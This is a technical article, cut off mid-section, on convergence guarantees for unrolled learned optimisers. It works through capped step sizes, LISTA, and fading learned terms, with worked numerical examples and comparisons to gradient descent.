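# Convergence guarantees for learned optimisers built by unrolling gradient steps

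## What an unrolled learned optimiser is, and what it can mean for one to converge

A learned optimiser is an iterative method for solving optimisation problems whose update rule contains parameters fitted beforehand to sample problems. Engineers use such methods to solve many similar problems quickly, such as reconstructing medical images from scans, recovering a sparse signal from a few measurements, or setting the antennas of a base station each time the radio channel changes. A classical method comes with a theorem that covers every problem of a stated class. A learned one can need far fewer steps on problems like those in its training set, but *Learning to Optimize*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, points out that it may lack a solid theoretical basis and typically fails on problems of a different kind. A convergence guarantee for a learned optimiser is an attempt to recover some of the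 assurance that the classical theorem gave.

A common way to build a learned optimiser is to unroll a classical method. The designer fixes the number of steps, treats each step as a layer of one neural network, and trains all the layers together.

### Gradient descent and two conditions on the objective

The classical method underneath is gradient descent. To minimise a function f, the objective, it starts at some point x₀ and moves repeatedly against the gradient ∇f, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase:

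xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − s∇f(xₜ)

Here t counts the steps and s is the step size. A small s wastes steps, and a large one can throw the point across the valley to somewhere higher on the other side. How large is too large depends on how fast the gradient can change. A function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, and in that case

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (β/2)‖y − x‖² for all x and y.

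Putting in a gradient step of size 1/β gives f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (1/2β)‖∇f(xₜ)‖². So every step lowers the objective, by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient. This does not yet say how close the objective is to its minimum f*, because the gradient could be tiny a long way from the minimum. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality rules that out. It requires a fixed μ > 0 such that

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) for all x.

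Combining the two inequalities and repeating over t steps yields

f(xₜ) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/β)ᵗ (f(x₀) − f*).

In optimisation, this geometric decay is called linear convergence. Polyak proved the result in 1963. The short proof above appears in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016), which used it to revive interest in the condition. The paper also showed that the condition is weaker than the main alternatives proposed for proving linear convergence, and that it does not require f to be convex.

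Least squares is a common test problem for such proofs. Given a matrix M and a vector y, the problem is to find the x that minimises f(x) = ½‖Mx − y‖². The gradient is Mᵀ(Mx − y), and β can be the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM or any number above it. *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Song, Lin and Xu, 2025) assumes that M has more columns than rows and that its rows are linearly independent. Then Mx = y has infinitely many solutions and f* = 0. If M = (1, 1) and y = 1, for example, every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a minimiser. Strong convexity, the textbook assumption behind linear convergence, fails here because it allows only one minimiser, but the PL inequality still holds. Write r for the residual Mx − y and β₀ for the smallest eigenvalue of MMᵀ, which is positive because the rows are independent. Then ‖∇f(x)‖² = rᵀMMᵀr ≥ β₀‖r‖² = 2β₀f(x), which is the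 PL inequality with μ = β₀.

The constant can be very small, though. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) recall Francis Bach's objection that, with a small enough μ, the linear rate may be slower over any reasonable number of steps than gradient descent's rate on convex functions without PL. If μ/β is one in a million, a thousand steps shrink the linear bound by only 0.1%. The classical bound for convex functions, which is proportional to 1/t, shrinks by a factor of 1,000 between the first step and the thousandth. When a theorem guarantees linear convergence, it therefore helps to check the constant first.

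Karimi and colleagues add that PL cannot hold everywhere for standard neural-network training objectives, since these have points of zero gradient that are not global minima. A learned optimiser involves two objectives. The problem it solves may well satisfy PL, but its own training loss, as a function of the network's weights, satisfies PL at best locally, and even that has to be proved.

### How T steps become a network

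Suppose the user can run only T steps. Gradient descent is then a fixed chain of T operations, and one can draw it as a network with T layers. Banert, Ringh and colleagues (2018) explain in *Data-driven nonsmooth optimization* that this is a feedforward network with T parameters if each step has its own step size, and a recurrent network with one parameter if all the steps share a step size. The computation is the same, but one can now learn the step sizes by training.

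Song and colleagues go further and let a small neural network with weights W produce the step sizes afresh at every step:

Xₜ = Xₜ₋₁ − (1/β) Pₜ ⊙ ∇F(Xₜ₋₁), where Pₜ = 2σ(output of the last layer)

X stacks the variables of N training problems, and F is the sum of their objectives. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so every coordinate has its own step size. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) lies between 0 and 1, which keeps each step size between 0 and 2/β; this is a capped step size. The network takes the current point and its gradient as inputs and uses the same W at all T steps. When the last layer's weights are zero, every entry of Pₜ equals 1 and the model is plain gradient descent with step size 1/β. Song and colleagues start training with those weights at zero.

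The training loss is the objective at the final point, F(X_T), as a function of W. Computing it does not require knowing the solutions of the training problems. Banert and colleagues note that subtracting the true minimum would change the loss only by an amount that does not depend on the parameters.

Training by gradient descent requires the derivative of this loss with respect to W. Since W acts at every step, the derivative is a sum of T terms:

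∂F/∂W = Σₜ (∂F/∂X_T) (∂X_T/∂Xₜ) (∂Xₜ/∂W)

The last factor is the direct effect of W at step t. The middle factor carries that effect through the remaining steps and is a product of T − t matrices, one per step. Software evaluates the sum backwards from the final step, a procedure called backpropagation through time. Many designers, including Song and colleagues, simplify the calculation by treating the network's inputs as constants when they differentiate.

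Training involves two counters that are easy to confuse. Here t counts inner steps, which the solver takes on one problem, and k counts training steps, which update W. Each training step requires a forward and backward pass through all T inner steps.

### What training may change

The design closest to the classical algorithm learns only step sizes. In the tutorial *Deep Unfolding*, Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025) give the example of a radio transmitter that must recompute its settings whenever the channel changes. Its designers kept the classical algorithm, fixed the number of iterations and trained a separate step size for each. In simple cases no training is needed. For objectives ½xᵀAx − bᵀx with A fixed and b random, Banert and colleagues show that the best step size for a single step from x₀ = 0 is the average of ‖b‖² divided by the average of bᵀAb.

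A bolder design learns matrices and thresholds, and this is where unrolling began. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, wanted to represent an image patch X by a code Z with few non-zero entries. The classical algorithm for this, ISTA, repeats

Z(t) = h_θ(W_e X + S Z(t − 1)),

where h_θ pulls every entry towards zero by θ and sets the smallest ones to zero exactly. In ISTA the matrices W_e and S and the threshold θ follow from the problem by formula. Gregor and LeCun fixed T and fitted all three by backpropagation, penalising the squared distance from codes that a conventional solver had computed in advance. They named the result LISTA. On patches of 10 × 10 pixels with 100-entry codes, one LISTA iteration matched 18 iterations of FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA, and with 400-entry codes it matched 35.

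The third design replaces the classical formula with a network that outputs the whole update. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues used a small recurrent network (an LSTM) that reads the gradient of one coordinate at a time and keeps a memory of past gradients. They trained it to minimise the sum of the objective over all T steps, because a loss on the last step alone made training inefficient. On random ten-dimensional least-squares problems, the trained network clearly beat Adam, RMSprop and other hand-designed methods with tuned step sizes. Andrychowicz and colleagues trace learned update rules back to work by Bengio and others in 1990, and the joint training of two networks, one teaching the other, to papers from 2001.

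Convergence is harder to guarantee when a network can represent any continuous update, because those updates include x → x + 1, which never converges, and x → 2x, which diverges from every starting point except zero. In *Towards Constituting Mathematical Structures for Learning to Optimize*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) use these two examples to argue that designers should exclude such updates from the search before training starts.

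### A solver with one weight

A small example that can be checked by hand will help with what follows. Let f(x) = ½(x − 1)², which has its minimum at x = 1 and gradient x − 1. The true smoothness constant is 1, but suppose the designer knows only the upper bound β = 2. (With β = 1, gradient descent would reach the minimum in one step and leave nothing to learn.) The solver starts at x₀ = 0, has a single weight w, and uses the step size (1/β)·2σ(w·gradient), which here is σ(w(x − 1)).

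When w = 0, the step size is always ½, and the error |x − 1| halves at every step, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125. The PL inequality holds with μ = 1, so the theorem above guarantees that the objective falls to at most an eighth of its starting value in three steps. It actually falls to a sixty-fourth, so the bound is loose, as such bounds usually are.

At w = −2 the first gradient is −1, so the first step size is σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and the error drops to 0.119. The next two steps reduce it to 0.053 and then 0.025, a fifth of what gradient descent reaches. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first step. As the gradient shrinks, σ returns to ½ and the solver goes back to halving its error at each step. Training has therefore improved the constant but not the rate, and the solver's error stays at a little under a fifth of gradient descent's however long it runs.

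The sum over steps shows how training would get there. With T = 3 and w = 0, the direct effect of w on each new point is −¼ times the squared gradient, and every later step halves it. The three contributions to the derivative of x₃ are therefore −0.0625, −0.0313 and −0.0156, or −0.109 in all. Multiplying by x₃ − 1 = −0.125 gives a loss derivative of about 0.0137, which is positive, so a training step lowers w, towards −2 and beyond.

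### Five claims that go by the name of convergence

Shlezinger and colleagues sort the theory of unrolled methods into three groups: convergence of the solver, generalisation, and guarantees for training. Checking a particular theorem requires a finer division, because the first group includes both proofs that suitable weights exist and proofs about a solver that is actually running.

| Claim | What stays fixed | What goes to its limit |
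|---|---|---|
| Good weights exist | The class of problems | Inner steps t, with weights the prover is free to choose |
| Training finds good weights | T and the training problems | Training steps k; the training loss approaches its minimum |
| The solver converges for any weights | The weights, good or bad | Inner steps t; the objective approaches f* |
| The solver does well on new problems | T | The number of training problems N; the gap between the average loss on new problems and the training loss closes |
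| The solver does well beyond T steps | The trained weights | Inner steps t, past the T used in training |

None of these implies the one below it.

The best-known proofs that good weights exist concern sparse-recovery networks such as LISTA. Shlezinger and colleagues note that these proofs do not guarantee that standard training will find those weights. The one-weight solver shows how training can fail to do so. Many weights work for this solver, since any sufficiently negative w brings the error after three steps below a given tolerance. But if training starts at w = 10, the first step size is about 0.00005 and the solver hardly moves. The loss is 64 times its value at w = 0, while its derivative is about a hundred times smaller than at w = 0, so training barely changes w.

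Training can reach the exact optimum of its loss and still produce a solver that diverges. Song and colleagues describe the two kinds of convergence as "largely decoupled", and an example with two coordinates shows this. Let A have the diagonal entries 1 and 4, so that β = 4, and let b be (±1, ±0.1) with random signs. Suppose we train one uncapped step size for T = 1. Banert and colleagues' formula gives the optimal value as 1.01/1.04, or about 0.97, and gradient descent finds it easily because the loss is quadratic in the step size. One step from zero cuts the gap between the objective and its minimum from 0.50 to 0.011, whereas a step size of 1/β would leave 0.28. But if the solver keeps using the trained step size, the error along the steep coordinate is multiplied by −2.9 at each step, and after five steps the gap is about 50.

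A designer can guarantee convergence for any weights by restricting the update. Banert and colleagues do so in one version of their method, where training searches only among parameter values for which they have already proved convergence. They note that someone who will only run a fixed number of steps could drop this restriction and search a larger family, and extra parameters did improve performance in their experiments. The one-weight solver also converges for every w, because its step size always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks at each step and tends to zero. It converges even at w = 10, where the first step covers 0.005 per cent of the distance.

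Such a guarantee does not cover speed, so it does not show how well the solver will do on a new problem in the T steps available. For example, the weight w = −2 suits a minimum at 1. If the minimum moves to −1, the first gradient becomes +1, the first step size is σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, and the error after three steps is 0.61. Untrained gradient descent would have reached 0.125. The solver still converges, but training has made it slower on this problem. In the setting of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the training examples are themselves problems, so generalisation means transfer from one problem to another. Theorems about it normally assume that the new problems come from the same distribution as the old ones. A problem with its minimum at −1 violates that assumption if every training problem had its minimum at 1.

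A solver that does well on new problems may still fail when run past the T steps used in training. The two-coordinate family contains four problems, one for each choice of signs, and by symmetry the step size 0.97 works equally well on all four. A solver trained on any one of them therefore generalises perfectly to the other three, yet it diverges on all four if run for long enough. Gregor and LeCun wrote in 2010 that nothing guarantees their networks will reach the true code if run for more steps than in training. A proof of convergence for any weights covers the extra steps, but it does not guarantee that the solver will continue to outperform a classical method. Without such a proof, the evidence is experimental. Andrychowicz and colleagues took an optimiser trained to run for 100 steps, ran it for 200, and found that it still outperformed the hand-designed methods in a test on one small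 network that classified handwritten digits.

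## Designing an update that cannot raise the objective

The capped step size is the simplest restriction that gives a guarantee for any weights, and the smoothness inequality shows why it works.

### The descent inequality

Write g for the gradient ∇f(x), and suppose the solver moves coordinate i by −(pᵢ/β)gᵢ, where the network chooses the numbers pᵢ. Putting this step into the smoothness inequality gives

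f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (1/β) Σ pᵢgᵢ² + (β/2)(1/β²) Σ pᵢ²gᵢ²

= f(xₜ) − (1/β) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ/2)gᵢ².

In the first line, the middle term is the decrease from moving against the gradient, and the last term is the largest increase that curvature can cause. Each coordinate's net decrease is positive when pᵢ lies between 0 and 2 and zero at either end. If the output layer keeps every pᵢ in that range, as the sigmoid does in the model of Song and colleagues, the update cannot raise the objective, whatever the weights. The proof does not require convexity, and it covers problems quite unlike the training set.

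The guarantee requires a correct β. If the true smoothness constant is twice the designer's value, the safe range for p shrinks from between 0 and 2 to between 0 and 1. Without further knowledge of the objective, the range cannot extend beyond 0 to 2, because on f(x) = (β/2)x² the step multiplies x by 1 − p, which moves the point away from the minimum whenever p is negative or above 2.

The calculation still works when a full matrix P replaces the separate step sizes. The guaranteed decrease is then (1/2β)(‖g‖² − ‖g − Pg‖²), which is never negative if multiplying by I − P never lengthens a vector. *Greedy Learning to Optimize with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) allows a wider choice of matrices. It learns one per step, choosing each to make the next step as good as possible on the training problems, and proves convergence on those problems even when the matrices are neither symmetric nor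 positive definite. For a class of unseen functions, the proof relies on soft constraints during learning. The cap doesn't need these constraints because it doesn't depend on the training problems.

The cap limits progress in flat directions. Take f(x) = ½(x₁² + 4x₂²), so that β = 4, and start at (1, 1), where the gradient is (1, 4). With p = (1.9, 0.5), the inequality guarantees that f falls by at least 1.52, and it actually falls by 1.86. The bound is exact on the steep coordinate, but on the flat one it guarantees a fall of only 0.024, while the actual fall is 0.36. The flat coordinate could reach its minimum in a single step with p = 4, but that exceeds the cap.

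More generally, suppose a coordinate has curvature μ and does not interact with the others. A capped step leaves at least a fraction 1 − 2μ/β of the error in that coordinate, while gradient descent with step size 1/β leaves 1 − μ/β. With β/μ = 10,000, gradient descent takes about 23,000 steps to cut the error tenfold, and a capped solver takes at least 11,500 however well it is trained. Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum (a share of the previous move), cuts the error tenfold about every 460 steps at its standard rate. Learning capped step sizes can therefore roughly halve the work on such problems, but changing the method could save far more.

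### Why a falling objective may still stall

An objective that falls at every step need not reach its minimum. Let f(x) = ½x² with β = 1, and let the network output pₜ = 1/(t + 2)² at step t. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 1/(t + 2)², and the product of these factors is exactly ½. So x converges to half its starting value, and the objective never drops below a quarter of its initial value. With pₜ = 2 − 1/(t + 2)², x is the same distance from the minimum at each step but alternates between its two sides.

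To rule out both failures, the designer can keep every pᵢ between ε and 2 − ε for some fixed ε > 0. On that interval p(1 − p/2) is at least ε(1 − ε/2). Combining this with the PL inequality gives

f(xₜ₊₁) − f* ≤ (1 − ε(2 − ε)μ/β)(f(xₜ) − f*).

Setting ε = 1 recovers the rate of gradient descent, and ε = 0.1 guarantees 19% as much progress per step as gradient descent. Since ε(2 − ε) never exceeds 1, this argument limits how badly a learned solver can do but cannot prove that it is faster than gradient descent.

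Without the PL inequality, summing the guaranteed decreases still shows that the squared gradient norms have a finite sum. The gradient therefore tends to zero, although on a non-convex objective the solver may be approaching a point that is not a minimum.

A plain sigmoid's output can come arbitrarily close to the ends of its range, and in single-precision arithmetic 2σ(z) rounds to exactly 2 once z passes about 17. An output layer that computes ε + (2 − 2ε)σ(z) instead keeps the output at least ε away from both 0 and 2.

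Sometimes ε exists without being built in. Because the objective never rises, the solver stays in the region where f is at most f(x₀). If that region is bounded and the weights are fixed, the inputs to an ordinary feedforward network are bounded too, so its output stays at least some ε away from 0 and 2. But this ε can be too small to be useful. For example, the one-weight solver with w = 10 takes about 2,450 steps to halve an error that gradient descent halves in one. For least squares with more columns than rows, the region is unbounded because it contains a line or plane of solutions, so building in the floor is safer.

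### The rate that gradient descent already has

On least squares with linearly independent rows, plain gradient descent sets a demanding standard. With step size 1/β, the residual r = Mx − y follows

rₜ₊₁ = (I − MMᵀ/β) rₜ.

The eigenvalues of this matrix lie between 0 and 1 − β₀/β, where β₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of MMᵀ. Each step therefore multiplies the length of the residual by at most 1 − β₀/β, and the objective by at most the square of that factor. The PL argument gives a weaker bound on the objective, a factor of 1 − β₀/β per step.

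Song and colleagues compare their model with a different bound, (β/T)‖x₀ − x*‖², which falls only in proportion to 1/T. Their assumptions about M imply the linear rate, so the comparison understates what gradient descent achieves over long runs.

The choice matters less over short runs. The experiments use problems with 400 equations and 512 unknowns. If the entries of a matrix of that size are independent standard Gaussians, β₀/β is about 0.0038. When gradient descent starts from zero, the 1/T bound after 100 steps is about 0.33 of the initial objective, and the linear bound is 0.47. The linear bound becomes the better one after roughly 280 steps, and at 1,000 steps it is 0.0005, compared with 0.033 for the 1/T bound. An actual run of gradient descent would reach about 0.01 after 100 steps. A learned solver could beat both bounds at 100 steps and still be worse than gradient descent, the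 method it was meant to improve, so it should be compared with an actual run.

### The form that convergence forces on an update

Liu and colleagues approached the design from the other direction and asked what any convergent update must look like. They began with a general rule, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − dₜ(xₜ, ∇f(xₜ)), where dₜ is differentiable and a fixed constant bounds its derivatives. They then imposed two conditions:

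- At a minimiser x*, where the gradient is zero, the update dₜ(x*, 0) tends to zero as t grows.
- Every sequence that the rule generates converges to a minimiser.

For smooth convex objectives, they proved that such a rule can always be written as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − Pₜ∇f(xₜ) − bₜ,

where the matrices Pₜ stay bounded and the bias bₜ tends to zero. The proof takes a few lines. By the mean value theorem, the difference between dₜ(xₜ, ∇f(xₜ)) and dₜ(x*, 0) equals J₁(xₜ − x*) + J₂∇f(xₜ) for two bounded matrices J₁ and J₂. Take Pₜ = J₂ and put everything else into bₜ. The bias then tends to zero because xₜ tends to x* and dₜ(x*, 0) tends to zero.

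This proof assumes convergence, so the theorem cannot be used to establish it, and Liu and colleagues state that the form alone does not guarantee their two conditions. For example, Pₜ = (3/β)I with bₜ = 0 has the required form but doubles the error on (β/2)x² at every step. The conclusion also holds trivially with Pₜ = 0, because the steps of any convergent sequence tend to zero and the bias can therefore be the entire update. Saying that a model has the "Math-L2O form", as later papers call this design, therefore describes only its architecture, and convergence needs a separate proof.

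The form worked well as a guide to design in experiments. Liu and colleagues tested it on LASSO (least squares plus a penalty on the absolute values of the unknowns), drawing a new 250 × 500 matrix for each problem. The learned biases became small within ten steps but were not guaranteed to reach zero, and solvers with the biases fixed at zero performed better. The final model learns only a diagonal Pₜ and a momentum coefficient for each coordinate.

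After training on synthetic LASSO problems, this model reached machine precision on problems built from natural images, while two LSTM optimisers with unrestricted updates struggled to get within 1% of the optimal value. On logistic regression it needed almost 100 times fewer iterations than FISTA when the test problems resembled the training ones, and over 10 times fewer on real data. The restriction did not slow convergence here and seems to have helped. However, momentum can raise the objective temporarily, so the descent inequality does not apply to this model or guarantee the convergence seen in these tests.

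### Adding a learned term that fades

Suppose the designer keeps an ordinary gradient step and lets the network control only the bias. How quickly must the bias fade for convergence to follow? Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, study the update

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ) + vₜ, with 0 < η < 1/β,

and show that it is enough for the sum of ‖vₜ‖² over all steps to be finite. Their proof also starts from the smoothness inequality. For η = 1/(2β) it gives

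‖∇f(xₜ)‖²/(8β) ≤ f(xₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁) + 3β‖vₜ‖².

When we sum this over all steps, the differences of f telescope to at most f(x₀) minus the lower bound of f. The sum of the squared gradients is therefore finite, so the gradient tends to zero on any smooth objective that is bounded below. A single step may now raise the objective, and the proof limits only the total interference.

If vₜ only tended to zero, the gradient might not converge. On a sawtooth-shaped objective whose uphill ramps become ever flatter while its cliffs stay equally high and steep, a learned term slightly stronger than the slope can push the point up each ramp. The point then slides down the cliff, so the gradient never converges. Climbing one unit of height on a ramp of slope s with pushes of size 2ηs takes about 1/(ηs²) steps. The squares of those pushes add up to about 4η, however flat the ramp is. Over infinitely many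 ramps the total is infinite, which the condition on vₜ excludes.

Martin and Furieri also prove the converse, that any rule whose moves uₜ and gradients both have finite sums of squares can be reproduced exactly by setting vₜ = uₜ + η∇f(xₜ), which then has a finite sum of squares too. The construction therefore excludes only rules that converge too slowly for both sums to be finite. The proof allows vₜ to be any such sequence, and does not show that a particular network can represent or learn it. In practice, they use a recurrent network, built to be stable for any weights, to set the size of vₜ, and a second, unrestricted network to set its direction.

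They tested a version for noisy gradients on a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits. After 20 steps the classifier was 87.0% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the best hand-designed optimiser and 82.2% for an unrestricted LSTM. When they changed the classifier's activation function to ReLU, which they had not used to train the optimiser, the accuracies were 86.3%, 61.1% and 88.3% respectively. The optimiser with the guarantee was nearly five percentage points better than the LSTM in the first test and two points worse in the second.

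Convergence of this kind may be arbitrarily slow by the standards of linear convergence. Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, start instead from a base method that multiplies the distance to the solution set by at most γ < 1 at every step. Let δₜ be that distance. Adding a learned term gives δₜ₊₁ ≤ γδₜ + ‖vₜ‖. If ‖vₜ‖ ≤ cγᵗ, repeating the inequality yields

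δₜ ≤ γᵗ(δ₀ + ct/γ).

The exponential rate is preserved, with an extra factor that grows linearly in t. Conversely, every algorithm that converges at rate γ can be written as the base method plus a term that decays at the same rate, possibly multiplied by a polynomial in t. This requires the base update to be Lipschitz continuous (it magnifies differences by at most a fixed factor) and the target algorithm's steps to shrink at rate γ. The second condition excludes algorithms that reach the solution set and then cycle around it forever.

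The extra factor can dominate the bound over the number of steps a user actually runs. With γ = 0.9 and δ₀ = c = 1, the bound rises to over four times the starting distance near step 9 and does not return to the starting value until step 35. A solver limited to 20 steps therefore has no guarantee of progress, even though its linear rate is proven. Reducing c tightens the bound but also limits how much the network can help.

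The choice of base method also matters. Martin and colleagues use gradient descent for possibly non-convex functions that satisfy the restricted secant inequality, ⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x*‖², where x* is the minimiser nearest to x. (The paper prints μ/2 on the right, but its step size and rate match the inequality with μ.) Expanding the squared distance after one step gives the factor 1 − 2ημ + η²β², which is smallest at η = μ/β² and yields γ = √(1 − μ²/β²). With β/μ = 100, the bound gives 46,000 steps for a tenfold reduction in distance. On strongly convex functions, gradient descent with step size 1/β needs only 230. The PL inequality alone is not enough for this construction, because it guarantees that the objective falls steadily but not that the distance to x* does.

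Nesterov's method is a faster base, but its distance to the solution can rise temporarily. Martin and colleagues therefore allow a learned correction only once every N steps, with N large enough to guarantee that the base method makes progress in between. For β/μ = 10,000, the standard bound on the distance is roughly 100 × 0.995ᵗ times its starting value, so N has to be above 900. Quadratic objectives don't need this restriction because the iteration is linear, so the effects of separate corrections add up and each one dies away at the base rate.

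Martin and colleagues tested their method on least-squares problems, using Nesterov's method as the base. The systems were very ill-conditioned, built by adding random noise to a standard test matrix with β/μ of about 10⁸. They trained on 1,024 systems over 10,000 steps and tested on 256 new ones. The learned solver began by moving up the gradient, which raised the objective but built up momentum sooner. It then made better early progress than Nesterov's method, while the long-run rate stayed the same. A design that requires descent at every step rules out this strategy. The decay condition also made long training runs practical. Without it, training was so unstable that they cut the number of steps to 30.

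### Non-expansive operators

All these constructions rely on a smooth objective or a base method with a linear rate, and many solvers for constrained problems have neither. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *Learning to accelerate Krasnosel'skii-Mann fixed-point iterations with guarantees*, need only a non-expansive operator, meaning a map T that never moves two points further apart. The solution is a fixed point, where T(x) = x. Applying T repeatedly may fail, since T(x) = −x is non-expansive and just flips the sign for ever. The Krasnosel'skii–Mann iteration goes only part of the way, and the learned version adds a term vₜ:

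xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + λ(T(xₜ) − xₜ) + vₜ, with 0 < λ < 1.

Gradient descent on a β-smooth convex function f is a special case. The map T(x) = x − (2/β)∇f(x) is non-expansive, and moving a fraction λ of the way from x to T(x) is a gradient step of size 2λ/β. Since λ is at most 1, the step size cannot exceed the usual limit of 2/β.

Here the sum of ‖vₜ‖ must be finite, which is stricter than requiring a finite sum of squares. This is because the learned term can increase the distance to any fixed point by up to ‖vₜ‖ at each step, and the total increase must stay finite. The condition excludes some convergent sequences, as Martin and Belgioioso show with a T that sends every point to zero. The sequence x₀/t converges to the fixed point, but reproducing it requires vₜ of about λx₀/t, and the norms of these terms have an infinite sum.

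The excluded methods are slow, so excluding them may not matter much. Suppose that, near a solution, the distance from x to the set of fixed points is at most κ‖x − T(x)‖. Martin and Belgioioso prove that the construction then includes every method that converges linearly and fast enough from nearby starting points. Apart from the effect of vₜ, their bound multiplies the squared distance by κ²/(κ² + λ(1 − λ)) at each step. With λ = ½, this factor is 0.8 for κ = 1 and 0.9975 for κ = 10, so the guaranteed convergence is much slower on badly conditioned problems.

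They tested the method on finding the nearest point in the intersection of a ball and a plane that is almost tangent to it. The classical Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which alternates between the two sets, converges slowly in this geometry. After training on 32 points, the learned version moved along the surface of the ball and reached modest accuracy within a few iterations. Its average distance to the solution on 1,024 new points showed the same early gain. The example is three-dimensional and was chosen to be hard for the classical method, so it shows that a large gain is possible under the guarantee, but not how often one will occur.

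The averaging formula has no such effect when T is an unrestricted network. *Learning to Evolve for Optimization via Stability-Inducing Neural Unrolling* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for evolutionary search, which improves a whole population of candidate solutions, and describes its learned operator as "non-expansive-inspired". But if a network learned the map x → 3x, averaging it equally with the current point would give x → 2x, which diverges. To apply the theorem, a designer must either show that the network is non-expansive or keep a classical operator as T and learn only the fading term.

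### A worst case for a fixed budget

The constructions with a fading term have guarantees about what happens as t grows, but a user with a budget of T steps wants to know the worst result after exactly T. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) addresses this by learning only a sequence of momentum values and a few other settings for classical first-order methods, including the widely used solvers OSQP and SCS. Because these values are the same for every problem, performance estimation can compute a worst-case guarantee for a whole class of problems by treating the search for the worst problem as an optimisation problem. The training loss includes a term that pushes this guarantee towards a level the designer chooses.

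Liu and colleagues argued in 2023 that algorithms designed through performance estimation are much slower than learned ones on the particular problems a user cares about, because performance estimation restricts the whole path of the iteration. Training on both sample problems and the worst case partly answers this objection, since the designer can decide how much average speed to give up. But a fixed momentum sequence still cannot adapt to the gradients computed during a run, as the networks in the other designs can.

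## Proving that good weights exist: networks for sparse recovery

Capping the step size makes a solver safe for every choice of weights. Researchers working on sparse recovery instead left the weights free and proved that at least one choice makes the solver converge quickly.

### Sparse recovery, ISTA and LISTA

Sparse recovery is the task of finding a vector x* with few non-zero entries from measurements y = Mx* + ε, where M is a known matrix with more columns than rows and ε is noise. Infinitely many vectors fit y, and sparsity singles out x*. Shlezinger and colleagues give the example of super-resolution, where x* holds the coefficients of a sharp image in a basis such as wavelets, and M combines that basis with the blurring and downsampling that produced the low-resolution image y.

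A popular approach is to minimise the LASSO objective ½‖Mx − y‖² + λ‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This penalty has a kink at zero, so ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) takes a gradient step on the smooth part and then applies a soft threshold:

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ + (1/β)Mᵀ(y − Mxₜ)), with threshold θ = λ/β

Here β is the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM, and h(v) = sign(v)·max(|v| − θ, 0) is applied to each entry. With θ = 0.3, the entries 1, −0.5 and 0.2 become 0.7, −0.2 and 0. The threshold removes small spurious entries but also shrinks correct ones, so the LASSO minimiser differs from x* even without noise. For example, if M is the identity and an entry of y is 1, the corresponding entry of the minimiser is 1 − λ.

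In the version of Gregor and LeCun's LISTA that later theory studies, each layer has its own learned matrices and threshold:

xₜ₊₁ = h(Vₜy + Sₜxₜ), with threshold θₜ

Setting Vₜ = Mᵀ/β, Sₜ = I − MᵀM/β and θₜ = λ/β gives ISTA again. Training usually minimises the squared distance from the last layer's output to a known x*, so the target is the true signal rather than the LASSO minimiser.

### Why the two matrices must be linked

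Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, first asked what the weights must look like if the network succeeds. They assumed infinitely many layers, no noise and bounded matrices Sₜ. They also assumed that the output converges uniformly to x* for every signal x* with at most s non-zero entries, none larger than B in absolute value, where s is at least 2. Under these assumptions, they proved that θₜ and Sₜ − (I − VₜM) both tend to zero.

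The proof uses the fact that a late layer must map x* almost exactly to itself. On the non-zero entries this means

(I − Sₜ − VₜM)x* ≈ −θₜ sign(x*).

If we double x*, the left side doubles and the right side stays the same. The equation can hold for both signals only if both sides are close to zero. Repeating the argument for signals with different non-zero positions forces every entry of the matrix towards zero.

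Chen and colleagues therefore imposed the link on every layer. Writing Wₜᵀ for Vₜ, the network becomes

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ + Wₜᵀ(y − Mxₜ)), with threshold θₜ.

The linked network is ISTA with a learned matrix in place of M/β. In tests with 16 layers, its final output was as accurate as the original LISTA's, and its intermediate layers were more accurate. Without noise, the link is necessary for convergence only in the limit of late layers and sufficient only with suitable matrices and thresholds, although the paper describes it as necessary and sufficient. For example, if every Wₜ is zero, the link holds exactly but the network never leaves its starting point.

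### The linear error bound

The main theorem gives suitable matrices and thresholds. Let mᵢ and wᵢ be the i-th columns of M and W, with M scaled so that its columns have length 1. The theorem uses a W that minimises the largest |wᵢᵀmⱼ| over i ≠ j, subject to wᵢᵀmᵢ = 1 for every i. This minimum, written ν, is the generalised mutual coherence of M. It measures how much one entry of the signal must interfere with the solver's estimate of another.

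Without noise, entry i just before the threshold is

x*ᵢ − Σ wᵢᵀmⱼ(xⱼ − x*ⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i.

The entry's own error has disappeared because wᵢᵀmᵢ = 1. What remains is leakage from the errors in other entries, which is at most ν times their sum. Let Eₜ be an upper bound on ‖xₜ − x*‖₁ that holds for every permitted signal, and set θₜ = νEₜ. The threshold then has two effects:

- Where x* is zero, the leakage never exceeds the threshold, so the entry stays at zero. The solver produces no false positives.
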